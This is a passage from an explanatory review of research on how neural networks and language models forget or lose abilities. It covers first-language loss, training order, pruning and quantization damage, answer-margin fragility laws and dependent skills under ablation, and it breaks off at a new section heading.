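Other rules were almost unaffected. Since every edit also created a counterexample, the experiment shows the effect of a rule's frequency relative to its competitor's, not of its frequency alone. Li and Sreedhar could not predict exactly where the boundary lies. Their two predictions about how frequency would rank the rules failed, partly because their original method of counting examples missed the girls' names in the web text. Using a simpler count, they later found 4,547 cases supporting the pronoun rule and 9,908 favoring its competitor.

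Li and Sreedhar added sentences in which *she* followed girls' names to the web text, at up to three times the density found in TinyStories, and trained new models on it. None reliably kept the rule. When they put all the extra sentences before the point at which models usually lost the rule, one of the three models reached perfect accuracy, but it lost the rule again after the extra sentences stopped.

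That model clearly learned the rule early but still lost it once the support stopped. The failures in the other runs are harder to interpret because the added sentences used different names from the test. This prevented a model from passing by memorizing the sentences, but a model could have learned the right pronoun for the added names without applying the rule to other names.

The effect may also be limited to small models. Li and Sreedhar found the same rise and fall in the smaller models of Pythia, a public series with saved checkpoints from throughout training. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, lost the most, and the collapse no longer appeared at 410 million. A larger network may have enough capacity to store both the general preference for *he* and the conditions for using *she* instead.

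### Forgotten first languages

Emigration is a natural test of whether long early practice protects a language after the practice stops. Adults who emigrate usually keep at least some of their first language, but children can lose it entirely. Pallier and colleagues found that people born in Korea and adopted by French families no longer recognized Korean, though some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years. If learning itself entrenches a language, then the longer a network trains on its first language, the less likely it should be to forget it.

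Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, found no such protection in text models. They trained two kinds of language model, with 125 and 137 million parameters, six times over on 600 million tokens (words or parts of words) of English. They then switched to the same amount of German or Finnish. The models lost almost all their ability to predict English text, but kept it if training on English continued alongside the new language.

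The models still lost much of their first language when Constantinescu and colleagues extended training from six to 48 passes per language, with German or Finnish first and English second. The scores for German and Finnish are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for English, so it is unclear from this experiment whether longer training slightly reduced the loss. Starting the second language late did not clearly harm how well the models learned it, although people benefit from an early start.

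The models behaved more like adults when the researchers reduced their plasticity with elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes moving weights away from the values that the first language needs. A strong penalty preserved the first language but left the models almost unable to learn the second, while a weak one let them learn the second and forget the first.

Earlier work on small networks had found entrenchment, which suggested that this penalty should be unnecessary. Constantinescu and colleagues think those networks may have shown it because they were so small. Another difference is that Ellis and Lambon Ralph kept training their network on the early patterns. Even in Zevin and Seidenberg's network, early words began to decline once they became rare. Entrenchment may give early items an advantage while they are still practiced, but not preserve them after practice stops.

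Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) obtained a similar result with speech in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* They trained models on recordings of parents talking to young children in English, then in Japanese or French. The English phase lasted from 5,000 to 120,000 steps, and the second phase always lasted 120,000. They then tested whether the models could tell apart English sequences such as *dig* and *dog*.

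Models trained longer on English tended to lose more accuracy during the second phase, while those trained on it very briefly improved. Koga and colleagues measured the change in accuracy, and a model that had barely learned English had little to lose and could still gain general skill from exposure to another language. The pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that longer training made English more fragile, but it provides no evidence that longer training protects a first language.

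The researchers in both studies mainly measured what the models could still do, which may miss knowledge that survives in a form the model can no longer use. Constantinescu and colleagues found a hint of such knowledge when their models' scores dropped less on a set of tests that involved some further training in English than on tests given immediately. People adopted from Korea to Sweden and the Netherlands likewise relearn distinctions between Korean sounds unusually quickly.

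In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) looked for such savings in speech recognition models, which convert recorded speech to text. Each model has an encoder, which analyzes the sound in 12 successive layers, and a decoder, which produces the text. In their main example, they trained a model on German for 8,400 steps and then switched abruptly to French.

To measure how much German remained after the switch to French, the researchers connected the changing encoder to a decoder from before the switch. Within 4,000 steps, accuracy at predicting the next piece of German text fell to 25.9%. A decoder given scrambled sound scored 25.4% just by predicting likely text, so the encoder was by then contributing almost nothing. After much more training, the model handled French about as well as one trained only on French.

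Plantinga and colleagues then retrained the model on German. It reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had never been trained on German. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than a third model, which had learned English before French. The speedup therefore came mostly from the earlier training on German, not from having learned another language first.

A leftover trace does not always speed up relearning. In the two-weight network, $w_2$ still equals 0.5 after training on task B, yet relearning A takes exactly as many steps as learning it the first time, because the output again starts at 0. The German model's trace helped modestly. If a new learner needed 10,000 steps, the model that had previously learned German would need about 8,570.

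Most of the trace was in the first four layers, which represent basic features of sound before the network identifies speech sounds. To test whether these layers caused the saving, the researchers swapped groups of layers between the German-first model and the one that had learned only French. After a short adjustment to French, both models learned German. Swapping the first four layers reduced the German-first model's advantage more than swapping any other group. Plantinga and colleagues write in their abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the main text they say that the swap left the smallest gap and removed a significant fraction of the advantage.

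They argue that early layers resist change because revising a basic feature would disturb all the later layers that depend on it. Another possibility is that French uses many of the same sound features, so training on it would change them little. The English-first model also showed some advantage with German sounds, which suggests that at least part of the trace consists of features useful in several languages.

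In three of the four language pairs that Plantinga and colleagues tested, the trace was strongest after about 5,000 to 6,700 training steps on the first language, and more steps weakened it slightly. Their results are therefore compatible with the studies of first-language loss. A model can lose the ability to use a language, however long it trained on it, and still retain something that speeds relearning.

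### The same lessons in a different order

First-language studies do not isolate the effect of learning order, because they compare different materials and a second language can both replace the first and build on it. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this effect by giving learners the same examples equally often but in different orders.

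In the first experiment, 207 people learned to sort pictures of bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern, which gave eight combinations. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of them, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone had 240 trials in five blocks. For one group, exceptions made up a steady quarter of the trials. For another group, their share rose from none in the first block to half in the last, and for a third group it fell from half to none.

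The researchers also trained a small network with 32 hidden units on each participant's exact sequence of trials. They then estimated which strategy each person and network used in a final test without feedback.

| Order of training | People using the rule and exceptions | Networks using the rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions mostly late | 65% | 51% |
| Steady mixture | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions mostly early | 19% | 29% |

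Learners who saw the exceptions early often lost them once the rule dominated training. All learners had the same total practice, so the difference came from its timing. But the group that did best had also seen the exceptions most recently, which could have given it a temporary advantage.

Rubruck and colleagues tested this by adding a balanced block of 48 trials to the end of every network's training. The disadvantage of seeing exceptions early disappeared. The benefit of seeing them late, compared with a steady mixture, shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points of accuracy on exceptions. Most of the apparent disadvantage of learning exceptions early therefore came from what the network had practiced last, and a little balanced practice was enough to undo it. Exceptions taught late were still learned better, which is the opposite of what entrenchment would predict.

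A concentrated run of exceptions may help the network learn them by restoring features that weaken in the hidden layer once it learns the rule. Unless exceptions dominate the start of training, networks learn the rule first and come to represent the bugs mainly by the feature it uses. The other features then produce little activity and so only small weight changes, which makes exceptions hard to learn. Networks trained with a concentrated run of exceptions separated the two exceptions more clearly in their hidden layer.

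In a second experiment, learners first sorted different bugs, using either a single feature or a combination of two. Learning a single feature first should make the hidden layer neglect the others more. Introducing exceptions late raised accuracy on them by 5.1 percentage points in networks that had first learned a single feature, and by 1.8 points in networks that had learned to combine two. When Rubruck and colleagues kept the hidden layer fixed, the earlier task did not affect the size of the benefit. A larger group of 1,027 people also benefited more from late exceptions after learning the single-feature task.

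Earlier learning can therefore have a lasting effect by changing what the network represents, even when it no longer obviously influences the answers. It is less clear how long this effect would last in these small networks. The balanced block removed about a third of the benefit in only 48 trials, and more balanced practice might remove the rest, as the theory of linear networks predicts.

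## Random damage and compression in language models

Random damage shows how robust each of a trained network's abilities is more clearly than further training does, because further training pushes the weights in a direction that depends on the new data. Compression falls between the two, since engineers choose what to remove. Engineers routinely compress language models before deployment and often check only an average score, which can stay high even after some abilities have collapsed.

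### What pruned image classifiers get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, measured how pruning image classifiers affects individual categories and images. At each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but in 637 categories the change differed significantly from the average change. For about a tenth of the test images, the pruned networks' most common answer differed from the unpruned networks' most common answer.

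These images were difficult even for unpruned networks, which classified 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. In a sample of 1,230 images, 85 people judged that 44% of the sensitive ones required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the rest. They also found a wrong or inadequate label on 20% of the sensitive images and 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression harms performance on less frequent cases, though much of their evidence seems to involve ambiguous images more than rare ones.

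Toneva and colleagues' networks repeatedly forgot similar images during ordinary training. The pruning experiments also took place during training, with weights removed gradually, so a pruned network may never have learned a difficult image. Quantization, which came after training, also had uneven effects, though less so than pruning. Its most aggressive form significantly changed the relative accuracy of 119 categories.

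### Eight models, seven kinds of damage

Wang and Bagci studied whether the order in which language models lose capabilities depends on the damage or on the model. They used eight models from five families, all fine-tuned to follow instructions: Qwen2.5 in four sizes, Llama-3.2, Mistral, Gemma-2 and Phi-3.5.

Four of the seven kinds of damage were random. One added noise to every weight matrix in proportion to the spread of its weights, another set a random share of weights to zero, a third silenced random hidden units, and the fourth removed random whole layers other than the first and last. The other three were standard compression methods. Wanda prunes weights that are small and receive weak input. SparseGPT also prunes, but adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss. GPTQ stores weights with fewer bits and makes a similar adjustment. All three use sample text to decide what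 matters, which greatly reduces the harm. The doses covered roughly the same range of harm for each method, but the strongest dose in any model was 24% of weights for random zeroing, compared with 75% for Wanda.

The 16 tasks included adding two, three or four numbers, naming capital cities, copying a nonsense word and finding a code in a list given in the prompt. Ten came from public tests of science, common sense, reading and academic subjects. Each task had 300 questions, and a model had to answer them in four formats: choosing among candidate answers, writing the bare answer, writing it inside a JSON template (a structured format that programs can read) and writing it twice, separated by a comma.

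Wang and Bagci wrote down their predictions, success thresholds and analysis script before each stage. Some later tests were less strict because they used existing outputs. For several of these tests, the researchers had already seen the fragilities they wanted to explain, or earlier forecasts of accuracy.

### One dial for each kind of damage

The fit described earlier, $c(d) \approx \exp(-n\,h(d))$, assumes that a higher dose $d$ raises $h$ by the same amount for every task, while each task's corrected score $c$ falls at its own rate, $n$. Wang and Bagci scaled the values of $n$ so that their geometric mean was 1, which means a task with $n = 1.5$ fails one and a half times as fast as a typical one.

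Suppose an intact model scores 85% on an invented four-option test with $n = 1.5$. At a damage strength of 0.3, the model keeps $\exp(-0.45)$, or 64%, of its performance above chance, so its accuracy falls to 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.64, or 63%. The table compares this test with a task that is less sensitive to damage ($n = 0.5$), in which the model writes its answers and scores 90% when intact.

| Damage strength, $h$ | Fragile task: share kept | Fragile task: accuracy | Sturdy task: share kept | Sturdy task: accuracy |
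|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 77% | 95% | 86% |
| 0.3 | 64% | 63% | 86% | 77% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 43% | 67% | 60% |

The sturdy task falls to 86% at three times the damage strength. If another kind of damage gives the same two values of $n$, the fragile task will again fail first, even if the strengths of the two kinds of damage are not comparable.

For each combination of model and damage, the fit explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the logarithm of the scores. Wang and Bagci then split each task's fragility into a part due to the task and a part due to the answer format. The sum of these parts explained a median of 89% of the variation in fragility under random damage, so changing the format mostly raised or lowered the fragility of all tasks together rather than changing their order.

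### A shared order of loss

The models lost the tasks in nearly the same order under all four kinds of random damage, even though removing whole layers and adding slight noise everywhere disturb a network in very different ways. Within a model, the median correlation between the task effects of two kinds of damage was 0.90, over 35 pairs. Different models given the same kind of random damage also lost the tasks in similar orders, with median correlations between 0.83 and 0.91.

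The order in which a model lost capabilities under compression with Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ correlated with its order under random damage at a median of 0.875. Compression could easily have produced a different order by protecting whatever the sample text exercised. A few very sturdy or fragile tasks could have caused much of the correlation, but it was still 0.73 after Wang and Bagci removed the three sturdiest and the most fragile. Shuffling the task labels rarely gave a correlation above 0.18.

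In the Qwen family, the agreement between random damages fell from 0.96 at 1.5 billion weights to 0.76 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.84 at 32 billion, so the agreement in much larger models is uncertain. The order of loss is also far less stable for single questions than for whole tasks. For questions in the same task, the correlation between two kinds of random damage was only about 0.26, and it was hardly higher between two runs of the same kind.

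Wang and Bagci found three properties of the intact model that could predict this order: how large the answer margin is, how common the answer is, and how much of the answer the model has to write.

### How far the answer is from failing

A task's answer margin is the average gap in log-probability between the correct answer and the best wrong candidate. Tasks with smaller margins failed earlier in every model, and margins explained a median of 63% of the variation between tasks. Accuracy was a weaker predictor in six of the seven models where the two were compared, so the margin measures more than difficulty. A model can be equally accurate on two tasks but close to failing on only one of them.

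Broad labels such as "knowledge" are misleading because tasks under the same label can fail at different levels of damage. Naming the capitals of well-known countries had one of the four largest margins in every model and was among the last abilities to fail. Academic questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology had only middling margins and failed sooner than the average task. In arithmetic, each extra number to be added made a sum more fragile in all 20 comparisons.

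To see how margin and fragility should be related, suppose damage adds a random disturbance $\sigma\xi$ to the margin $m$ of a question, where $\sigma$ is the size of the disturbance and $\xi$ is random. The model still answers correctly as long as

$$m + \sigma\xi > 0.$$

Its chance of doing so depends only on the ratio $m/\sigma$, because doubling the margin has the same effect as halving the disturbance. The dial formula adds a second constraint, that a task's fragility and the strength of damage must multiply. If $\mu$ is the typical margin of a task, both can hold at every dose only if fragility is a power of the margin:

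$$n \propto \mu^{-\beta}, \qquad h \propto \sigma^{\beta}.$$

The exponent $\beta$ is 2 if the strength of damage grows with the variance of the disturbance, $\sigma^2$. This is a natural assumption for random deletion because each deleted weight adds a small, roughly independent disturbance. The variances of independent disturbances add up, so deleting twice as many weights doubles $\sigma^2$. A task with twice the margin should then fail at a quarter of the rate.

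Estimates of $\beta$ across the eight models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07. Their median, 1.95, is close to the law's value, but Wang and Bagci derived the law after seeing the data. They have registered a test on two new models but have not yet listed its result.

The law can only be approximate. Consider a two-option question whose margin $m$ receives Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The corrected score is $c = 2\Phi(m/\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling the noise from half the margin to the full margin multiplies $-\log c$ by 8.2, an exponent of about 3. The next doubling multiplies it by 2.5, an exponent of 1.3, and the one after that by 1.7, an exponent of 0.8. An exponent near 2 may therefore be an average over the doses in the experiment. Real tasks contain questions with many different margins, which probably smooths these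 changes and helps the simple formula fit.

The main idea does not need an exact exponent. Bullinaria's network likewise lost the items nearest the threshold first.

### Rare answers go first

Within a task, common answers outlasted rare ones. Wang and Bagci counted how often each capital appeared with its country in Dolma, an open collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of training text. The developers of the eight models have not disclosed their training data, so these counts are only a proxy for how often each pair appeared in it. For each capital that the intact model always named correctly, Wang and Bagci measured survival as the average accuracy in naming it across all the damaged versions.

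Frequency and survival had a median correlation of 0.42 for capitals. The index wrongly returned a count of zero for Bulgaria and Italy, and with better counts the correlation rose to 0.48. For a set of science questions with short written answers, the correlation was 0.38. It was only 0.08 when the answer was a code given in the prompt, so the model did not have to recall it. The effect appeared under all seven kinds of damage.

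Whether a fact survived depended on the frequency of the answer rather than that of the question's subject. When Wang and Bagci held the country's frequency constant, common capitals still survived better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.70. The country's frequency had no consistent effect when they held the capital's frequency constant.

The damaged models' errors also shifted toward common answers. When a model gave the wrong capital from the list, that capital was more frequent than the right one in 62–100% of cases, depending on the model. However, only 2–11% of the wrong written answers named another capital on the list. Wang and Bagci compare this shift, and the early loss of rare facts, with semantic dementia and the small networks built to imitate it.

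### Choosing, writing and filling in templates

Written answers failed sooner than answers chosen from a set of candidates. Under random damage, median fragility was 1.5 times as high for a bare written answer as for a chosen one, 2.5 times as high for an answer in JSON, and 8 times as high for an answer written twice. Compression gave similar ratios.

Most of the extra loss in the two stricter formats came from failures to follow the template. When the format required writing the answer twice, 83% of the errors at moderate damage broke the template, and 79% of these responses still contained the correct answer. When Wang and Bagci counted any response containing the right answer as correct, JSON was only 1.6 times as fragile as choosing, and writing the answer twice was 1.9 times as fragile. A bare answer was still 1.45 times as fragile, so writing is harder than choosing even without a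 template.

The researchers could not explain why writing an answer twice was much more fragile than writing it in JSON. JSON should fail first, because its template has more symbols that must be exactly right. Four measures of the intact model's confidence also failed to separate the two formats properly.

A response with several requirements can fail even when it meets most of them. *ACE-Compression* (Ning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that compressed models usually kept more of their ability to follow individual instructions than to follow all the instructions in a prompt. Probability alone can explain this. If a model follows each of three instructions 90% of the time, independently, it follows all three only 73% of the time.

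A damaged model that fails to write an answer has not necessarily lost it completely. Ning and colleagues compared how often a model solved programming problems on its first attempt with how often at least one of 100 attempts worked. Repeated sampling recovered some of the success lost on the first attempt. The correct program had presumably become less probable than a wrong one but could still be sampled, as one would expect if damage had turned a small positive margin into a small negative one.

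### Forecasts and failed predictions

If a model's weak points are the same under every kind of damage, measuring them once should help predict the effects of compression. Wang and Bagci measured each task's fragility under random damage, then used four tasks to estimate how strongly a given compression had affected the model. Together, these predicted accuracy on the remaining twelve tasks with a median error of 11–12 percentage points. Assuming that every ability had lost the same fraction gave an error of 20–21 points.

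Using task fragilities from other model families worked almost as well, with errors of about 12 points. A task's fragility therefore seems to come much more from the task and its format than from how a particular developer trained the model.

The forecasts were still off by more than the preregistered limit of 10 points. That limit was probably too ambitious, since two random lesions of the same severity typically differ by slightly more than that. The results also failed a check on the correction for guessing. When Wang and Bagci set chance to zero for every written answer, even on questions with listed options, choosing an answer withstood damage better than writing one in only five of the eight models, not the seven they had required.

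GPTQ was a more serious exception. Within each model, the order in which capabilities were lost under GPTQ matched the order under random damage fairly well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.90. But the median correlation between different models' orders under GPTQ was only 0.095, compared with 0.92 for Wanda and 0.93 for SparseGPT. Some of this could be noise, because the comparison covered only six pairs of models and at most four GPTQ settings per model. Quantization might also affect each model differently, because the rounding error depends on the spread of the weights. In an exploratory test, the order of loss under random two-bit quantization mostly agreed well with the orders under other kinds of random damage, but agreed poorly in Qwen2.5-7B.

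Long answers were the other clear exception. Wang and Bagci used noise and Wanda pruning to test four models on mathematical reasoning, programming, following instructions and calling software functions. They had predicted that at least 75% of the 16 task–model pairs would keep roughly the same place in the order under both kinds of damage, but only 10 did. Mathematical reasoning became more fragile under pruning in three of the four models. The shared order therefore applies to short answers, while the effect on long chains of steps depends more on the type of damage.

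### Why earlier studies disagreed

Earlier studies reached conflicting conclusions about whether compression harms factual knowledge more than other abilities, but they also used different formats, scoring rules and kinds of facts.

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, found that pruned language models lose factual recall early. They pruned Vicuna, a family of chatbot models, and asked it to write answers to trivia questions. With every pruning method, the models had lost more than 5% of their original performance by the time 30–35% of their weights were removed. But models with more than half of their weights removed were still good at summarizing text and at finding answers in a passage given in the prompt. Performance declined more gradually on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects than on trivia, which Jaiswal and colleagues attributed to the models selecting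 answers instead of generating them.

These results fit Wang and Bagci's account reasonably well. Trivia questions often have uncommon answers, which a model must both recall and write. When the answer is in a passage, the model does not have to recall it, so it hardly matters how common the answer is.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that compression preserves knowledge and harms reasoning. After Wanda removed half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the model kept 84% of its score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, while two of the three reasoning tests required written solutions. The next table applies the correction for guessing to six of their results.

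| Test | Format | Intact score | After pruning | Share of score kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | Choice | 61.4% | 40.6% | 66% | 43% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Choice | 53.5% | 45.0% | 84% | 70% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | Choice | 79.1% | 68.2% | 86% | 80% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Written | 76.8% | 19.5% | 25% | 25% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | Written | 30.2% | 7.6% | 25% | 25% |
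| GPQA-Diamond (expert science) | Choice | 33.3% | 23.3% | 70% | None |

Correcting for guessing lowers the average share kept on the three knowledge tests from 79% to 64%. That is still far above the 25% kept on the two written mathematics tests, so guessing explains only part of the gap. Von Rad and colleagues suggested that GPQA-Diamond (last row) seemed robust because it is multiple choice, and the correction supports them, since the pruned model scored below chance. But the intact model scored only eight points above chance, so this test is a poor measure of damage either way.

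The remaining gap could come from having to write the answer, from the number of steps, or from both. Studies of layer removal help separate these possible causes. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of a model's layers, then fine-tuned it on answers the intact version had written. Llama recovered about 90% of its original performance on classification tests but only 63% on tests that required written answers. When Wang and Bagci corrected for chance, the gap roughly halved across the published comparisons.

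Shrestha and colleagues also gave models simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and looked only at the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama caused many errors. The model did not have to write out any reasoning, so the damage had affected arithmetic itself. Retraining on school mathematics problems raised Llama's score on them from 0.9% to 51.5%, still below the 79.3% it scored before pruning. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

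In a hardware-fault study that Wang and Bagci reexamined, models that reasoned step by step withstood the faults better than models that answered the same questions directly. A longer answer gives an error more chances to occur, but it may also give the model a chance to recover from it.

Studies disagree about how compression affects rare knowledge. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, tested three models with 11 compression methods on PopQA, a set of questions about more and less popular people, places and things. The models were more accurate about popular entities both before and after mild compression, but they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on obscure ones. When Wu and colleagues pruned the models in a regular pattern, such as removing two of every four weights, the share of accuracy kept for obscure entities was 23 to 40 percentage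 points above the overall share.

Wang and Bagci attribute this result to how Wu and colleagues grouped the facts. A question about an obscure entity can have a very common answer. The occupation of a little-known member of parliament, for example, is "politician", which a badly damaged model might produce anyway.

Such default answers can reverse the apparent order of loss. Suppose a model correctly answers 45% of questions about popular entities and 15% of those about obscure ones, and 5 points in each group come from default answers that damage does not affect. If damage removes half of the other correct answers, the scores fall to 25% and 10%. The model keeps 56% of its original score for popular entities and 67% for obscure ones, although it lost the same share of real knowledge in both groups.

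Wang and Bagci also object that the comparison was not limited to facts the intact model knew. This is true of the main measure, but Wu and colleagues also report the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. Their formula divides by all questions in a group, but the reported losses of up to 99% make sense only as shares of the correct answers. After mild layer removal, the model lost 19% of its correct answers about obscure entities and 38–40% of those about the others. Default answers could still explain the difference, because they count as correct before the damage. On a second set of questions, the order of the groups was less consistent. Wang and Bagci did not reanalyze either dataset, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

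Ning and colleagues found that compressed models kept broad academic knowledge better than little-known facts about particular characters, and that the gap was wider under pruning than under quantization. This is what we would expect if compression removes rare facts first. But separate tests measured the two kinds of knowledge, and the comparison did not correct for guessing, so the tests may have differed in more than the rarity of the facts.

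### When the models learned what they kept

These results do not show that the models lost the most recently learned abilities first. Wang and Bagci tested only finished models, in both the main study and its supplement, and did not measure when the models learned each task or fact. Their results could support that claim indirectly if models learn common facts earlier and also lose them later.

There is good reason to expect language models to learn common facts sooner than rare ones. Linear networks and Munro and Cottrell's small network both learned frequent patterns sooner, because each pattern needed roughly the same number of presentations. If language models are similar, they will be shown a common fact the necessary number of times earlier in training.

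Errors in finished models also suggest that obscure facts, as a group, are probably learned late. Before compression, the Llama model that Wu and colleagues tested was about 30 percentage points more accurate on popular entities than on the rest. If a model gets a fact wrong when training ends, it has either not learned the fact yet or learned it and lost it again. But this evidence comes from facts that the model failed to learn, while Wang and Bagci measured the survival of learned facts. The order in which models acquire those learned facts could be less closely tied to frequency.

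Even a strong link between frequency and time of learning would not settle the matter, because two correlations don't simply add up to a third. The correlation between frequency and survival was 0.42 for capitals. Suppose the correlation between frequency and early learning were 0.8. The correlation between early learning and survival could then lie anywhere in the range

$$0.42 \times 0.8 \pm \sqrt{(1 - 0.42^2)(1 - 0.8^2)},$$

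or from −0.21 to 0.88. If frequency were the only connection between them, it would be 0.34. To guarantee that early learning and survival go together at all, the correlation between frequency and early learning would have to be above 0.91.

The results do not rule out an effect of when a fact was learned. A fact's survival under random damage predicted its survival under compression much better than its frequency did, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 compared with 0.23 to 0.37. Holding frequency and the answer margin constant only reduced the correlation between the two kinds of survival to between 0.51 and 0.63, so something else about a fact must protect it against many kinds of damage. That could be early learning or the fact's connections to other facts. It could even be the margin itself, measured more accurately, since Wang and Bagci measured the margin for choosing an answer, while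 the model had to write these answers.

A direct test would use a model with checkpoints saved throughout training, such as one of the Pythia models. Researchers could record when the model first names each capital reliably, then damage the final version and check whether capitals learned early survive more damage than those learned late with the same frequency and margin. This would test the version of the claim in which all the facts are available from the start but some take longer to learn.

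Testing facts that enter the training data late would require training the model in stages, with early and late facts shown equally often overall, as Zevin and Seidenberg did for words. Counting how often each fact appears in the whole dataset cannot replace staged training, because the count does not depend on when the fact appeared.

### Longer training and sensitivity to compression

Whether a fact survives damage depends on the ratio of its answer margin to the disturbance. Longer training should make facts more likely to survive if it increases their margins, but it can also change the size of the disturbance. In Wang and Bagci's experiments, the noise was proportional to the spread of the weights, and rounding errors in quantization tend to grow with the size of the weights that share a scale.

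For example, suppose longer training increases a task's margin by 20%, but quantizing the model to the same number of bits now disturbs it 50% more. The ratio of margin to disturbance falls to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8 of its earlier value. With an exponent of 2, the loss on the logarithmic scale becomes about 1.6 times as large (1/0.8²). A task that previously kept 80% of its above-chance performance after quantization would now keep about 71%. Longer training would therefore improve the intact model but make it more sensitive to compression.

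Answering this question requires comparing checkpoints of the same model. Wang and Bagci's study cannot settle it because its eight models differ in size, data and design as well as in length of training. In *Overtrained language models are harder to fine-tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues added noise to the weights of language models but, according to Wang and Bagci's audit, measured only perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Their results therefore cannot be used to rank one task against another.

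Higher overall sensitivity to damage would not by itself support the reverse-order claim. If longer training made every fact twice as fragile, all of them would fail at lower doses of damage, but in the same order as before. Testing the claim requires comparing facts the model mastered early with equally secure facts it mastered late, within the same checkpoint.

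## Targeted ablation and skills that depend on one another

Random damage causes a language model to lose abilities in much the same order each time. Targeted ablation can produce almost any order, because the researcher chooses what to remove. If one group of units handled French and another handled chess, the researcher could remove either ability and keep the other, regardless of which the network had learned first.

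When abilities share units, experimenters have less choice about which ability to remove first. If chess and French needed some of the same units, deleting those units would remove both abilities. Some orders of loss are then impossible, and the remaining ones can look like an effect of the order in which the network learned the abilities.

### How dependence imitates a reverse order

Suppose a network learns skill A, then learns skill B by reusing A's components and adding new ones. Removing the shared components destroys both skills, while removing only the new ones destroys B and spares A, so A is never lost alone. An observer who knew only the order of learning would see B fail first, or both fail together, and might conclude that A was more robust because the network learned it earlier.

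Parity is a simple example. The parity of a string of digits is 1 if it contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A network could learn the parity of the first three digits of a six-digit string and, separately, the parity of the last three, then learn the parity of the whole string by combining the two. For 100011, the halves have parities 1 and 0, so the whole has parity 1.

| Part removed | Parity of first half | Parity of second half | Parity of whole |
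|---|---|---|---|
| Units that compute the first half's parity | Lost | Kept | Lost |
| Units that compute the second half's parity | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Units that combine the two | Kept | Kept | Lost |
| Connections that report the first half's parity as an answer | Lost | Kept | Kept |

The last row is an exception, because the network still works out the parity of the first half and uses it to find the parity of the whole string, but can no longer give the first half's parity as an answer. The argument applies only to the parts of an early skill that the later skill uses, and most skills probably have other parts too.

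It also fails if the later skill develops a mechanism that doesn't use the earlier one. Many children learn to read by sounding out letters, then come to recognize common words by sight. A reader who lost the ability to sound out letters might still read those words, even though they needed that ability to learn them.

Dependence matters for random damage too. Suppose damage makes the network wrong about each half 10% of the time, independently. It gets the whole string right when both halves are right or both are wrong, since two errors cancel out, and this happens 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. After correction for guessing, with chance at 50%, the network keeps 80% of its performance on each half but only 64% on the whole, which is 0.8 squared. With $k$ parts, the corrected scores multiply in the same way:

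$$c_{\text{whole}} = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k$$

On Wang and Bagci's logarithmic scale, a skill that combines four equally fragile parts is therefore four times as fragile as each part, even if the damage doesn't affect the combining step. The formula is exact only for parity with independent errors, but it fits their finding that each extra number made a sum more fragile, and it doesn't assume anything about when the network learned each skill.

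### Learning a skill through its parts

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on a larger version of this task. Each input had 64 digits, plus four control digits that determined which groups of four digits counted. The answer was the parity of one group when one control digit was on, and the parity of all 16 digits in the four groups when all four were on.

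When the training mixture included both the simple tasks and the combined one, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples, and they learned the simple tasks first. None of the 40 networks trained only on the combined task learned it. The combined task made up a fifth of the mixture, so the successful networks had probably seen far fewer examples of it than the networks trained on it alone.

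This is strong evidence that learning the simple skills helps a network learn the combined one, but weaker evidence that the finished network still uses them. A network with two hidden layers could compute the group parities in the first layer and combine them in the second, and such networks did learn faster than those with one hidden layer. But 19 networks with one hidden layer also learned the combined task, and did so sooner than networks trained on that task alone, even though they had no second layer in which to combine the parities. The simple tasks must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps by making it easier for the network to find the 16 relevant digits among the 64.

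Michaud and colleagues tested whether they could keep one combined skill while deleting another that shared no digits with it. They removed the neurons that mattered least to the first skill. Its accuracy fell quickly, but 1,000 steps of further training, too few to learn the task from scratch, restored it. Even after the heaviest pruning that the first skill could recover from, the second could often partly recover too. They did not run the direct test of dependence, which would be to delete the units that compute a simple parity and see whether the combined task fails.

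Networks that differed only in their random starting weights varied a lot in how tightly the two skills were entangled. Extra training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons toward zero separated the two skills, and pruning then removed the second one permanently.

Two skills can disappear together because they use the same neurons, even if neither depends on the other. This overlap also limits a researcher's control over which skills are lost first. In a language model with about a billion parameters, Michaud and colleagues compared removing the neurons that seemed least important for Python code with removing neurons at random. After moderate retraining on Python, it made no difference which neurons they had removed.

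### Old attention heads in a new task

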